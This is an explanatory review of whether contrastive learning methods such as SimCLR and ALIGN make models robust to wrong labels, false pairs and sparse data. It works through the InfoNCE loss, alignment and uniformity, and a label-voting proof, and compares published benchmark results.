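# Contrastive loss and robustness to noise in training data: the argument and the evidence

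## The claim, the contrastive loss and five kinds of noise

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on pairs of items that belong together, such as two crops of one photograph or a photograph and its caption. Training adjusts the network until it produces similar outputs for the members of a pair and dissimilar outputs for unrelated items. The contrastive loss is the formula that measures how far the network is from that goal. Nobody has to label the photographs by hand, so the method can use very large collections of raw data. The trained network turns each item into a representation, a list of numbers that a second, simpler model can use for classification, search or recommendation.

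Raw data contain mistakes, such as wrong labels from annotators, captions that don't match their pictures, and clicks on things shoppers did not want. Many researchers hold that contrastive training copes with such mistakes better than ordinary supervised training, which teaches the network directly to predict labels. Ghosh and Lan (2021) made this claim in the title of their paper, *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness Against Label Noise*, called the method "very effective in preventing deep networks from overfitting noisy labels", where overfitting means memorising the errors along with everything else.

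The claim has also been made for recommender systems. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Graph Learning for Recommendation*, added a contrastive loss to a standard recommender to make it more accurate when purchase records are few and partly wrong. In the experiments of *Symmetric Graph Contrastive Learning against Noisy Views for Recommendation* (2024), supervised recommenders performed significantly worse as fake purchases increased, and self-supervised ones, which draw their training signal from the data itself, outperformed them at every noise level tested. *Quality-Aware Collaborative Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) states as background that contrastive learning improves representations "under sparsity and noise", provided the pairs are of good quality. For web data, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and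 Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, trained on more than a billion images with uncurated text and concluded that the size of the collection could compensate for its errors.

The word "noise" means something different in nearly all of these papers. We cannot test the claim until we separate these meanings, which requires some understanding of the loss.

### What the loss computes

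An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector, called its embedding. Most contrastive methods rescale every embedding to length 1, so they all lie on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. The similarity of two embeddings is then their dot product, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Contrastive training needs pairs, and SimCLR, the image method from *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), makes them from single photographs. It crops a photograph at random, distorts the colours and blurs the result, then repeats this with new random settings. These random changes are called augmentations, and the two results, called views, form a positive pair. One view is the anchor, the item under comparison. The views of every other photograph in the batch (the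 group of items that the network processes in one step) are negatives, which the loss pushes away from the anchor. Ghosh and Lan ran SimCLR on small photographs in batches of 1,024, which makes 2,048 views, so each anchor had one positive and 2,046 negatives. ALIGN, the model that Jia and colleagues built, takes its pairs from the web instead. Each pair is an image and its alt-text, the short description that a page's author attaches to it. ALIGN's batches held 16,384 pairs, and for each image the other 16,383 texts were the negatives.

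The standard formula is InfoNCE, which takes its name from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It treats training as a multiple-choice question: given the anchor, which candidate is the positive? Write $s^+$ for the similarity between anchor and positive, $s_i^-$ for the similarity between the anchor and the $i$-th of $K$ negatives, and $\tau$ for the temperature, a positive number that divides every similarity. Then

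$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i^-/\tau}}$$

The fraction is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer.

Suppose an anchor has similarity 0.8 to its positive and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0 to three negatives, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 4.95, 1.49, 1.22 and 1.00, which sum to 8.67. The probability of the positive is 4.95 / 8.67, or about 0.57, and the loss is −ln 0.57, about 0.56. A model that could not tell the four candidates apart would give each a probability of 0.25 and have a loss of 1.39. Training lowers the loss by raising the similarity to the positive or lowering the similarities to the negatives.

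A lower temperature concentrates the loss on the most similar negatives. The push on each negative is proportional to its share of the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the most similar negative, the one at 0.2, receives 40 per cent of the total push on the three. At 0.1 it receives 67 per cent, while the loss itself drops to about 0.004 because the softmax gives the positive almost all the probability. Real systems often use even lower temperatures. When Jia and colleagues learned the temperature during training, it settled near 1/64, where a lead of 0.1 in similarity multiplies a candidate's odds by about 600, compared with 1.2 at a temperature of 0.5.

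None of this involves class labels, which are used only afterwards, if at all. Researchers may freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its embeddings (a linear probe), the case that Xue and colleagues analysed mathematically. Or they may continue training the whole network with labels (fine-tuning), as Ghosh and Lan did. In fine-tuning, wrong labels can damage the encoder as well as the classifier.

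### Alignment and uniformity

Much of the argument for robustness rests on two properties that Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, defined and measured. Alignment is the closeness of positive pairs. With $f$ for the encoder and $(x, y)$ for a positive pair,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert^{\alpha}\right], \quad \alpha > 0$$

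which is the average distance between the members of a pair, raised to a power $\alpha$ (usually 2). Uniformity is the evenness with which all embeddings cover the sphere. Here $x$ and $y$ are two inputs picked independently of each other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t \lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert^2}\right], \quad t > 0$$

A pair of embeddings at the same point contributes 1 to the average and a distant pair contributes almost nothing, so crowding raises the value. Lower is better for both quantities.

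A model can have one property without the other. Take four photographs with two views each, and an encoder that places the eight views on a circle. Encoder A puts all eight on a single point. Encoder B spaces them evenly, 45 degrees apart, but lands the two views of each photograph on opposite sides of the circle. Encoder C gives each photograph its own point, 90 degrees from the next, and puts both views there. With $\alpha = 2$ and $t = 2$, averaging uniformity over all pairs of distinct views, the values are:

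| Encoder | Alignment loss | Uniformity loss |
|---|---|---|
| A: everything on one point | 0 | 0 |
| B: evenly spread, views of a photograph opposite | 4 | −2.36 |
| C: one point per photograph | 0 | −1.87 |

A is perfectly aligned but useless, since no classifier can separate identical vectors. This is called collapse, and Wang and Isola produced it by weighting alignment much more heavily than uniformity. B is spread out but equally useless, because it misses what the two views have in common. C is the useful one, though its better alignment comes with a slightly worse uniformity score than B's. That trade-off is unavoidable because, as Wang and Isola note, no encoder can achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity when the pairs come from a finite set of photographs.

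They also proved that minimising InfoNCE encourages both properties. As the number of negatives grows without limit, the loss, less a constant that depends only on that number, approaches the sum of two terms. Perfect alignment minimises the first, and a perfectly uniform encoder, if one exists, minimises the second. The gap from this limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of negatives.

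### Five places where noise or scarcity enters

In the most common experiment, the errors are in class labels, which are used only after contrastive pretraining. Ghosh and Lan used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. They replaced a chosen share of the labels, called the noise rate. Symmetric noise replaces a label with one drawn at random. In their version the draw can return the true label, so at a noise rate of 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, about 19 per cent of the labels are still right. Asymmetric noise replaces a label with that of a similar class, so that trucks become automobiles and cats and dogs are swapped. Ghosh and Lan also used Clothing1M, a million photographs from online shops with labels taken from the surrounding web text. About 38 per cent of those labels were already wrong.

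Input noise is damage to the items themselves. *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning* (2025) reports an experiment that added random noise with a standard deviation of 70 to every pixel of CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 255. Methods that use cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, scored highest, and self-supervised contrastive learning fell behind contrastive methods that use labels. The self-supervised methods had not trailed in this way when the noise was in the labels instead of the pixels. The proposed explanation is that a method without labels relies only on the similarity between inputs, which the pixel noise had degraded.

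Noise can also affect the positive pairs. Chuang, Hjelm and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Contrastive Learning against Noisy Views*, list several ways in which a pair can be false: a crop so extreme that the two patches share nothing, a video dubbed with an unrelated soundtrack, or a caption out of sync with the footage. The loss still pulls the two members of a false pair together, and it pulls hardest on pairs with low similarity, which false pairs tend to have. The severity of the noise varies a good deal between experiments. The corrupted pairs in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) join photographs of two different species from the same broad group, so even a "wrong" pair is partly right. *Fast and Featureless Node Representation Learning with Partial Pairwise Supervision* (2026) swaps the labels "related" and "unrelated" for a share of the training pairs in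 Cora, a network of scientific papers, which corrupts both positives and negatives.

Negatives can be false even when no one has made an error. SimCLR takes them from the batch without regard to class, so on a dataset with ten equally common classes, one negative in ten belongs, on average, to the anchor's own class. The loss pushes those away from the anchor too. Jia and colleagues ran into this problem when they fine-tuned ALIGN on Flickr30K, a set of some 30,000 captioned photographs. False negatives become likely when the batch is nearly as large as the training set, so they cut the batch from 16,384 to 2,048.

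Sparse data differs from incorrect data, since every record may be correct. Recommender systems suffer from sparsity most. *RaDAR* (2026), a study of a contrastive recommender, includes a set of Yelp reviews with a density of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, or about 16 recorded interactions for every 100,000 possible pairs of user and item. Sparsity makes noise worse, because one accidental click among five recorded interactions is a fifth of what the system knows about that person. The two conditions still need separate tests, and *RaDAR* provides them. One test replaces 5 to 25 per cent of the genuine links with spurious ones. Another varies the sparsity, and there the model's lead was wide under extreme sparsity and smaller under moderate sparsity. Replacing links is also harsher than adding them. Wu and colleagues added false links equal to as much as 20 per cent of the originals, which at the maximum makes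 one link in six false but keeps every genuine link. Replacing 20 per cent makes one link in five false and removes a fifth of the genuine ones.

All five kinds of noise occur in the data that a model learns from. Three related subjects are also called robustness, and results from them often come up in discussions of training noise. The first is corruption of the inputs at test time, when a model trained on clean pictures has to classify blurred or grainy ones, which *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) studies. The second is distribution shift, where the test items are clean but of an unfamiliar kind. ALIGN classified drawings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects with 92.2 per cent accuracy, against 88.9 per cent for CLIP, a similar model from the same year, but this result does not measure how much harm the bad alt-texts did in training. The third is deliberate attack, in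 which somebody alters an input to force an error. To isolate the effect of bad training data, experimenters corrupt the training set and leave the test set clean, as Wu and colleagues did, and as the Cora experiment did with its pairs.

### Three measures that can disagree

Two models trained on the same corrupted data can be compared by their accuracy on a clean test, by how much accuracy they lose relative to training on clean data, or by how far they lead some baseline. Ghosh and Lan's figures for CIFAR-100 with 20 per cent symmetric noise show that these comparisons can disagree. Three of the rows below use the same loss, $L_q$, a version of cross-entropy designed to tolerate wrong labels, but start the network from random values, from an encoder trained with labels on a shrunken copy of ImageNet (a much larger photograph collection), or from a SimCLR encoder trained on the CIFAR photographs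 alone. The fourth row is DivideMix, a strong method that sorts the examples into probably clean and probably mislabelled and uses the second group without its labels.

| Method | Accuracy, clean labels (%) | Accuracy, 20% noise (%) | Drop (points) | Lead over $L_q$ from random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_q$, random start | 76.76 | 66.81 | 9.95 | – |
| $L_q$, ImageNet start | 81.51 | 77.22 | 4.29 | +10.41 |
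| $L_q$, SimCLR start | 75.36 | 73.33 | 2.03 | +6.52 |
| DivideMix | 78.9 | 77.3 | 1.6 | +10.49 |

The contrastive initialisation ranks third of four by accuracy under noise, but its accuracy drops half as much as that of the ImageNet initialisation, a result Ghosh and Lan highlighted. It is 6.5 points more accurate than the same loss from a random initialisation and 4 points less accurate than DivideMix. At a noise rate of 90 per cent, the SimCLR initialisation reaches 55.93 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.83 for the ImageNet initialisation and 31.5 for DivideMix.

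The drop is the easiest of these to misread. A classifier that guesses at random shows no drop when labels are noisy, and a model with a low clean score has less to lose than one with a high score. Most figures in the clean column also come from training with plain cross-entropy (DivideMix's come from a related recipe), so a row's drop mixes the effect of the noise with the effect of changing the loss. The networks differ in size as well. The size of a lead depends on the baseline and on whether it is given in per cent or in points. Ghosh and Lan report in their abstract that starting from SimCLR and training with plain cross-entropy beats the best earlier method by "more than 50%" under heavy noise. On CIFAR-100 at 90 per cent noise, accuracy is 52.11 per cent against 31.5, which is a large gain in both relative terms (65 per cent) and absolute terms (about 21 points).

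### The argument in five premises

Supporters seldom state the whole argument in one place, but its parts are easy to collect from their papers. Each premise addresses a different kind of noise, and the premises are largely independent, so one can be false while the others are true.

1. Contrastive pretraining does not use labels, so wrong labels cannot damage the encoder. In the words of *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026), building pairs from views of one image "naturally shields label information". As a statement about the encoder this is true by construction. Whether the classifier trained on top, which does see the labels, also resists them is a further question, and Xue and colleagues needed assumptions to prove that it does: views of items from one sub-class must resemble each other and differ from the views of every other sub-class. The premise lapses altogether for the supervised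 contrastive loss, which uses labels to choose its positive pairs.

2. Alignment cancels noise. Two views of a photograph share their subject and differ in crop, colour and blur, so an encoder that gives both the same vector has to disregard the differences. Parulekar, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations*, describe an image as content (what makes it a cat) plus style (how the picture happens to look), and assume that augmentation changes only the style. This works for noise that changes from one view to the other. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) contains the objection that such accounts do not specify which factors count as nuisance, or how the choice of augmentations settles the matter. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, supply a case where it goes wrong. They trained encoders on short sequences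 of a moving system, and noise that stayed roughly constant within a sequence ended up in the embeddings in preference to the motion they were after.

3. Uniformity protects the signal. An encoder that spreads its embeddings over the whole sphere keeps, as Wang and Isola put it, as much information about the data as possible, so a few noisy features cannot squeeze out the rest. The difficulty is that information includes noise. Whatever tells one photograph from another helps to spread them, a scratch on the lens as much as the animal in the frame. Uniformity also pushes two different dogs apart, and the loss contains no instruction to keep them together. Parulekar and colleagues proved that minimising InfoNCE does group the dogs when the encoder is limited enough that it cannot split them without also splitting some photograph from its own views. For an arbitrarily powerful encoder they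 showed that no useful guarantee exists.

4. Hard negatives sharpen the result. A hard negative is one whose embedding lies close to the anchor, and Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, argued that representations improve when training concentrates on such cases. Wu and colleagues found that InfoNCE does some of this automatically, to a degree that the temperature controls, as the 40 and 67 per cent shares in the worked example illustrate. The danger is that an item of the anchor's own class is also likely to lie close to it. A method that prefers near neighbours may therefore pick out false negatives, as *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2022) illustrates with species of cat.

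5. Scale averages errors out. Jia and colleagues wrote that the scale of their collection "can make up for its noise", and the Cora experiment has a small version of the same effect: with 100,000 training pairs instead of 50,000, accuracy held steadier as the share of flipped pairs rose. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions. It does nothing about an error that repeats, such as a file size or a photographer's name attached as alt-text to thousands of unrelated pictures, which would teach the model that those pictures belong together. Jia and colleagues did not leave that case to scale. Before training they deleted every text that more than ten images shared, "1920x1080" among them.

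## Wrong labels: pretraining that never sees them

Wrong labels cannot affect an encoder trained without labels, but the classifier on top is trained on all of them, and a large network can memorise them individually. Keeping wrong labels out of the encoder therefore helps only if a good encoder makes the classifier less susceptible to them. Xue and colleagues proved that it does, but their result depends heavily on the conditions they assume.

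### How a linear classifier can outvote wrong labels

The proof begins with the augmentation graph, a construction from earlier theoretical work. Every view that augmentation could make from any photograph is a point on the graph. The link between two views $x_i$ and $x_j$ has a weight equal to the probability that a single photograph, picked at random, produces both:

$$w_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x^*}\left[\mathcal{A}(x_i \mid x^*)\,\mathcal{A}(x_j \mid x^*)\right]$$

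Here $\mathcal{A}(x_i \mid x^*)$ is the probability that augmentation turns photograph $x^*$ into view $x_i$. Two crops of one cat photograph are strongly linked, while a crop of a cat and a crop of a lorry have almost no link, since hardly any photograph could produce both.

Xue and colleagues then divide each class into sub-classes, groups of items that look alike, such as apples and oranges within the class "fruit". They make two assumptions about them:

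$$\frac{1}{1+\delta} \le \frac{w_{sj}}{w_{tj}} \le 1+\delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{st}} \le \xi$$

On the left, all three views come from the same sub-class. If $\delta$ is small, the links inside a sub-class are about equally strong, and the sub-class is called "compact". On the right, $i$ and $j$ come from different sub-classes, while $s$ and $t$ share one. If $\xi$ is small, links between sub-classes are much weaker than links inside them, and the sub-classes are called "distinguishable".

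The next step connects the graph to the loss. In place of InfoNCE the proof uses a close relative, the spectral contrastive loss:

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

The first term rewards similarity between the members of a positive pair $(x, x^+)$. The second penalises similarity of either sign between views drawn independently. Minimising this loss amounts to finding the encoder whose dot products $FF^\top$ come closest to $\overline{A}$, where $\overline{A}$ is the matrix of suitably rescaled link weights and $F$ is the matrix of embeddings, with one row per view.

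A tiny dataset shows what that encoder looks like. Take three cats and two lorries, with one view each, and let both assumptions hold perfectly ($\delta = \xi = 0$). Then

$$\overline{A} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

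The embeddings that reproduce this table give all three cats one vector and both lorries another, at right angles to the first. A singular value measures how strongly the rows of a matrix extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions. These embeddings use only two directions, so $F$ has two large singular values and the rest are zero. In the general theorem, $\bar{K}$ sub-classes similarly give $\bar{K}$ large singular values. Their directions line up with the true labels, and the remaining singular values have a sum of order $\sqrt{\delta} + \xi$.

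A linear classifier then learns from the noisy labels. Xue and colleagues analyse ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, on large weights. The penalty scales the classifier's use of each direction by $\lambda/(\lambda+\beta)$, where $\lambda$ is the square of the direction's singular value. With $\beta = 0.1$, a direction with $\lambda = 1$ keeps 91 per cent of its influence and a direction with $\lambda = 0.01$ keeps 9 per cent. To memorise that one particular cat is labelled "frog", the classifier would have to tell that cat from the others. Only the faint directions, where $\lambda$ is small, distinguish it, and the penalty removes nearly all of their influence.

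In the ideal case, the prediction for a picture in sub-class $S$ reduces to

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \tilde{y}_i$$

where $\tilde{y}_i$ is the label, right or wrong, that picture $i$ carries. This is a vote. If the three cats carry the labels "cat", "cat" and "frog", every one of them scores 0.61 for cat and 0.30 for frog (with $\beta = 0.1$), and the mislabelled cat comes out as a cat.

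### How much noise the vote can bear

The vote goes wrong only if some wrong label is more common in a sub-class than the right one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of labels that are wrong, and $c_{\max}$ the largest share of any sub-class's errors that goes to a single wrong class. The right label has a share of $1-\alpha$ and the most popular wrong one a share of at most $\alpha c_{\max}$, so the right label wins as long as

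$$\alpha < \frac{1}{1 + c_{\max}}$$

With ten classes and symmetric noise, the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, so $c_{\max} = 1/9$ and the limit is 90 per cent. If each class is a single sub-class of 5,000 photographs and 89 per cent of the labels are wrong, about 550 photographs in each class keep the right label. Each wrong label appears about 494 times, so the right label still has the most votes. At exactly 90 per cent, all ten labels have 500 votes, and the vote can't identify the right one.

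| Type of noise | Share of errors going to the most popular wrong class | Tolerated share of wrong labels (ideal case) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, symmetric | 1/9 | 90% |
| 100 classes, symmetric | 1/99 | 99% |
| Half of all errors go to one class | 1/2 | 67% |
| All errors go to one class | 1 | 50% |

The published theorem is a little stricter. It multiplies $c_{\max}$ by the ratio of the largest sub-class to the smallest, which would lower the limit for ten classes from 90 to 82 per cent if the largest were twice the size of the smallest. The proof is loose here, since the vote is taken separately within each sub-class and the sub-class's size cancels out. The theorem also subtracts a term that grows with $\sqrt{\delta}/\beta$, so the limit is lower when sub-classes are less compact.

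The threshold does not depend on contrastive learning. Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels*, use a more general derivation in which a classifier should stay robust up to the same limit, about 88 per cent wrong labels for nine classes. Their networks, trained from scratch on medical images, deteriorated before reaching it. They attribute the gap to the encoder, which learns worse features from wrong labels. On this account, the correct answer is still the most common label, and pretraining supplies an encoder whose features let the classifier learn it.

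Real photographs satisfy the compactness assumption much less well than the toy example does. The assumption requires that crops of two different cats be nearly as likely to come from one photograph as two crops of the same cat. Taken literally, this is false, because almost no photograph yields crops of both cats, and the graph of a real dataset would split into a separate component for each photograph. The argument works only if the encoder still places different cats close together, which is why Parulekar and colleagues restrict the encoder in their proof. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* describes contrastive learning without class labels as "unable to form compact cluster structures".

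The assumption of fully separate sub-classes matters more as the number of classes grows. If the sub-classes overlap slightly, the singular values and their directions shift by an amount of order $\bar{K}^{5/2}\xi$. The factor $\bar{K}^{5/2}$ is about 316 for ten sub-classes and 100,000 for a hundred. The ideal limit of 99 per cent for a hundred classes therefore does not predict accuracy on CIFAR-100, and in the experiments of Xue and colleagues the linear classifier did worse there than on CIFAR-10 at the same noise level. The proof also needs an encoder that minimises the loss exactly and has at least as many embedding dimensions as there are sub-classes. Its guarantee covers only the true labels of the training photographs. For new photographs, Xue and colleagues found experimentally that accuracy on the true training labels closely tracked accuracy on the test set.

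### Plain cross-entropy under heavy noise

Ghosh and Lan ran a harder test than the theory covers. They fine-tuned the whole network for 120 epochs (passes through the data), and one of their methods was ordinary cross-entropy, which has no defence against wrong labels. At their 90 per cent noise rate on CIFAR-10, 19 per cent of the images in each class still have the right label and 9 per cent have each wrong one, so the right label is about twice as common as any other.

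| Starting point | Training on the noisy labels | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Cross-entropy | 42.7 | 10.1 |
| Random | DivideMix | 76.0 | 31.5 |
| ImageNet, pretrained with labels | Cross-entropy | 62.7 | 38.9 |
| SimCLR | Cross-entropy | 82.9 | 52.1 |
| SimCLR | MW-Net | 90.2 | 57.6 |
| ImageNet, pretrained with labels | MW-Net | 90.9 | 58.2 |

MW-Net, short for Meta-Weight Network, learns how much weight to give each training example by checking the effect on a small set of clean labels. From a random start it managed only 25.8 and 5.3 per cent on the two datasets. From a SimCLR start it became one of the strongest methods in the comparison. Ghosh and Lan concluded that such methods had been failing for want of good visual features. (Their running text gives DivideMix 93.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 at this noise rate. That is its score at 80 per cent noise, and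 their table has the correct 76.)

The jump from 42.7 to 82.9 per cent overstates what SimCLR contributed, because the random-start figure for cross-entropy came from earlier work with a ResNet-18, while the SimCLR runs used the much larger ResNet-50. When Xue and colleagues replaced a SimCLR-pretrained ResNet-32 with a ResNet-34, which has 46 times as many parameters despite the similar name, accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 80 per cent noise rose from 30.3 to 69.4 per cent. They attribute this to larger networks getting closer to the minimum of the contrastive loss, as their theory requires. They did not report the larger network's accuracy without pretraining, so the table doesn't show whether their explanation is right or whether larger networks do better regardless of pretraining.

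Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, remove this difficulty by using the same ResNet-18 for both models. They trained one copy from random values for 10 epochs, and pretrained another with SimCLR for 100 epochs before the same 10 epochs of labelled training. Their noise always picks a wrong class, so at a rate of 80 per cent, 80 per cent of the labels are wrong. At that rate, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 27.3 per cent from the random start and 57.2 per cent from the SimCLR start, averaged over five runs. On CIFAR-100, it was 9.7 and 23.0 per cent. With clean labels, the gain shrinks to 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100, so most of it is specific to noise. However, the training schedule is short, and the baseline is weak, scoring only 83.3 per cent on clean CIFAR-10.

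*XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own method, which uses a pair of ResNet-18 networks, reaches 95.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 68.0 on CIFAR-100 in the same 90 per cent benchmark. Several other recent methods also beat everything Ghosh and Lan tested. XMix still depends on pretraining without labels, but it uses the resulting encoder to find each picture's neighbours, the ten pictures with the closest embeddings. When the classifier judges a picture's label to be clean, XMix also accepts any neighbour with the same label. When a label is suspect, XMix replaces it with a new one based on the classifier's predictions for the picture's neighbours.

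XMix is close to the vote in the proof, but it takes the vote among ten neighbours instead of a whole sub-class. The proof also explains how XMix can score 56.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a noise rate of 98 per cent, where DivideMix scores 17.2. Under the formula that Li and colleagues give for their noise, the random draw can return the true label, as it can in Ghosh and Lan's version, so 11.8 per cent of the labels are right and each wrong class has 9.8 per cent. About 88 per cent of the labels are therefore wrong, just under the theoretical limit of 90.

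### Where the gain shrinks

Most real datasets have far fewer than 90 per cent of their labels wrong, and at lower rates the benefit of pretraining is small. Xue and colleagues added SimCLR pretraining to three methods that already resist label noise. Mixup trains on blends of two pictures and their labels, Crust selects examples that affect the network in similar ways, and ELR discourages the network from drifting from its early predictions. All use the same ResNet-32, and each cell gives the accuracy without and then with pretraining.

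| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | CIFAR-10, 80% noise | CIFAR-100, 20% noise | CIFAR-100, 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 89.7 → 90.8 | 40.7 → 74.8 | 64.0 → 64.4 | 15.1 → 30.3 |
| Crust | 85.3 → 86.5 | 33.8 → 77.9 | 62.9 → 63.0 | 18.5 → 34.8 |
| ELR | 90.6 → 91.3 | 69.5 → 77.7 | 63.6 → 64.7 | 23.4 → 35.9 |

The gains are about one point or less at 20 per cent noise and 8 to 44 points at 80 per cent. When four in five labels are right, a good robust method can find enough correct ones by itself. In 2026, XMix still adds only 0.3 points to DivideMix and 0.1 to ProMix, a stronger method of the same kind, at 20 per cent noise on CIFAR-10. Ghosh and Lan's figures include a small loss at 20 per cent noise on CIFAR-100, where MW-Net scored 74.0 from a random start and 73.2 from SimCLR, though on different networks.

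Asymmetric noise is harder because the wrong labels in a class agree with each other, which makes the vote closer. Ghosh and Lan's version for CIFAR-100 moves a label to the next class in a group of five related ones. At a rate of 40 per cent, 60 per cent of a class's labels are right and the other 40 per cent are all the same wrong label. Under symmetric noise at the same nominal rate, the right label has about the same share, but no wrong label has more than half a per cent. Errors in the neighbourhoods that the encoder forms therefore do more damage under asymmetric noise. With cross-entropy, starting from SimCLR raised accuracy at 40 per cent asymmetric noise from 42.7 to 54.3 per cent. ELR reached 73.7 per cent without any pretraining, and the best SimCLR combination, with MW-Net, reached 64.9. On CIFAR-10, MW-Net with SimCLR did better, with 92.6 per cent against 90.4 for ELR.

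Khanal and colleagues came to a similar view with medical images. When they restricted label errors to related classes, such as confusing COVID-19 with other chest infections but never with a healthy lung, good features no longer guaranteed robustness. In the XMix results, the size of the gain depends on which method is being helped. DivideMix gained 9 points on CIFAR-100 at 40 per cent asymmetric noise, while ProMix, which started 21 points higher, gained 0.3.

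Labels with natural errors are the most relevant test, and here the improvements are modest. On Clothing1M, where about 38 per cent of the labels are wrong, Ghosh and Lan reached 73.3 per cent accuracy with cross-entropy after SimCLR pretraining, compared with 68.9 after ImageNet pretraining. The two best competing methods, DivideMix and ELR+, both reached 74.8 with ImageNet pretraining. After SimCLR pretraining, cross-entropy and two noise-tolerant losses scored within 0.1 points of one another.

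CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N are the original image sets relabelled by human annotators, with up to 40 per cent of the labels wrong. On these sets, Szczecina and colleagues raised the accuracy of a plain ResNet-18 by 3.7 to 6.0 points by pretraining it with SimCLR. XMix, which builds on a much stronger baseline, improved on ProMix by at most 0.4 points. Mini-WebVision has some 61,000 pictures from Google's image search, with an estimated 20 per cent of labels wrong. XMix scored 80.2 per cent on it, and three other recent methods scored more than 81. On a version of the same set, Xue and colleagues had earlier found that pretraining improved ELR by 3.3 points and Mixup by 5.0. Pretraining helps with natural label errors, but it helps less as the rest of the method improves.

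### What happens when training continues

The proof covers only a frozen encoder, but fine-tuning exposes the encoder to the wrong labels. Xue and colleagues extend their argument to the beginning of fine-tuning, when a network behaves almost like a linear model. In place of the embedding matrix, they use the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output of the network changes when each weight changes. They computed it for 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and found that pretraining had greatly shrunk the smaller singular values, which serve to memorise individual labels, but had hardly improved the match between the large ones and the true labels. So in this phase, pretraining seems to help by making the network fit wrong labels more slowly.

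In their experiment with 80 per cent noise on CIFAR-10, a randomly initialised network began to fit the mislabelled photographs within a few epochs. The pretrained network took much longer, but eventually fitted them too. In most of their comparisons, fine-tuning all layers gave higher test accuracy than training only the last layer, but it eventually overfitted, and heavy noise made this more likely. Szczecina and colleagues saw the same delay over 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 at 60 per cent noise, where the pretrained network's accuracy reached a higher peak and declined more slowly than that of the network trained from scratch.

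One response is to freeze the encoder. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, trained a linear classifier on frozen self-supervised features with no correction for noise, and got the best result then known on the CIFAR-N challenge. They explain this with their own theory, in which the outcome depends on how much signal about the true class remains in the noisy labels at each point. But a frozen encoder has to be good enough already. When Khanal and colleagues froze most of a small network that they had pretrained on medical images, results were worse on all five of their datasets than when they let it adapt.

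The practical solution is to combine contrastive pretraining with a method that limits memorisation of wrong labels. Methods that sort clean from mislabelled examples, such as DivideMix, begin with a warm-up phase in which they train on all the labels, and the noise damages their features during this phase. Researchers call this the warm-up obstacle. A pretrained encoder starts the warm-up with usable features, and the sorting that follows limits the overfitting that pretraining only delays.

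### Whether the contrastive loss earns the credit

Pretraining with labels on a different, cleaner dataset also keeps noisy labels away from the encoder at first. Ghosh and Lan do this with ImageNet, and their tables allow 30 direct comparisons with SimCLR under symmetric noise, across three training methods, five noise rates and two datasets. SimCLR scores higher in 19 of them, including all ten with plain cross-entropy, which has no protection of its own against bad labels. Its advantage with cross-entropy grows with the noise. At a noise rate of 95 per cent on CIFAR-10, cross-entropy scored 66.1 per cent from SimCLR and 39.1 from ImageNet. With MW-Net, which already discounts bad labels, ImageNet pretraining scores higher in eight of the ten comparisons, and at 80 per cent noise on CIFAR-100 it leads by 71.3 to 64.1. A method of this kind can make better use of ImageNet's stronger features.

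Many ImageNet classes overlap with CIFAR's, which gives ImageNet pretraining an advantage on CIFAR that it lacks elsewhere. Only two of Clothing1M's fourteen classes appear in ImageNet, and on that dataset starting from SimCLR weights beat starting from ImageNet weights by more than four points. Khanal and colleagues also found that the better starting point depended on the subject matter. ImageNet weights beat pretraining on the target images for DermNet, a collection of skin photographs taken with ordinary cameras, but did worse on ultrasound scans, even though the ultrasound set was smaller.

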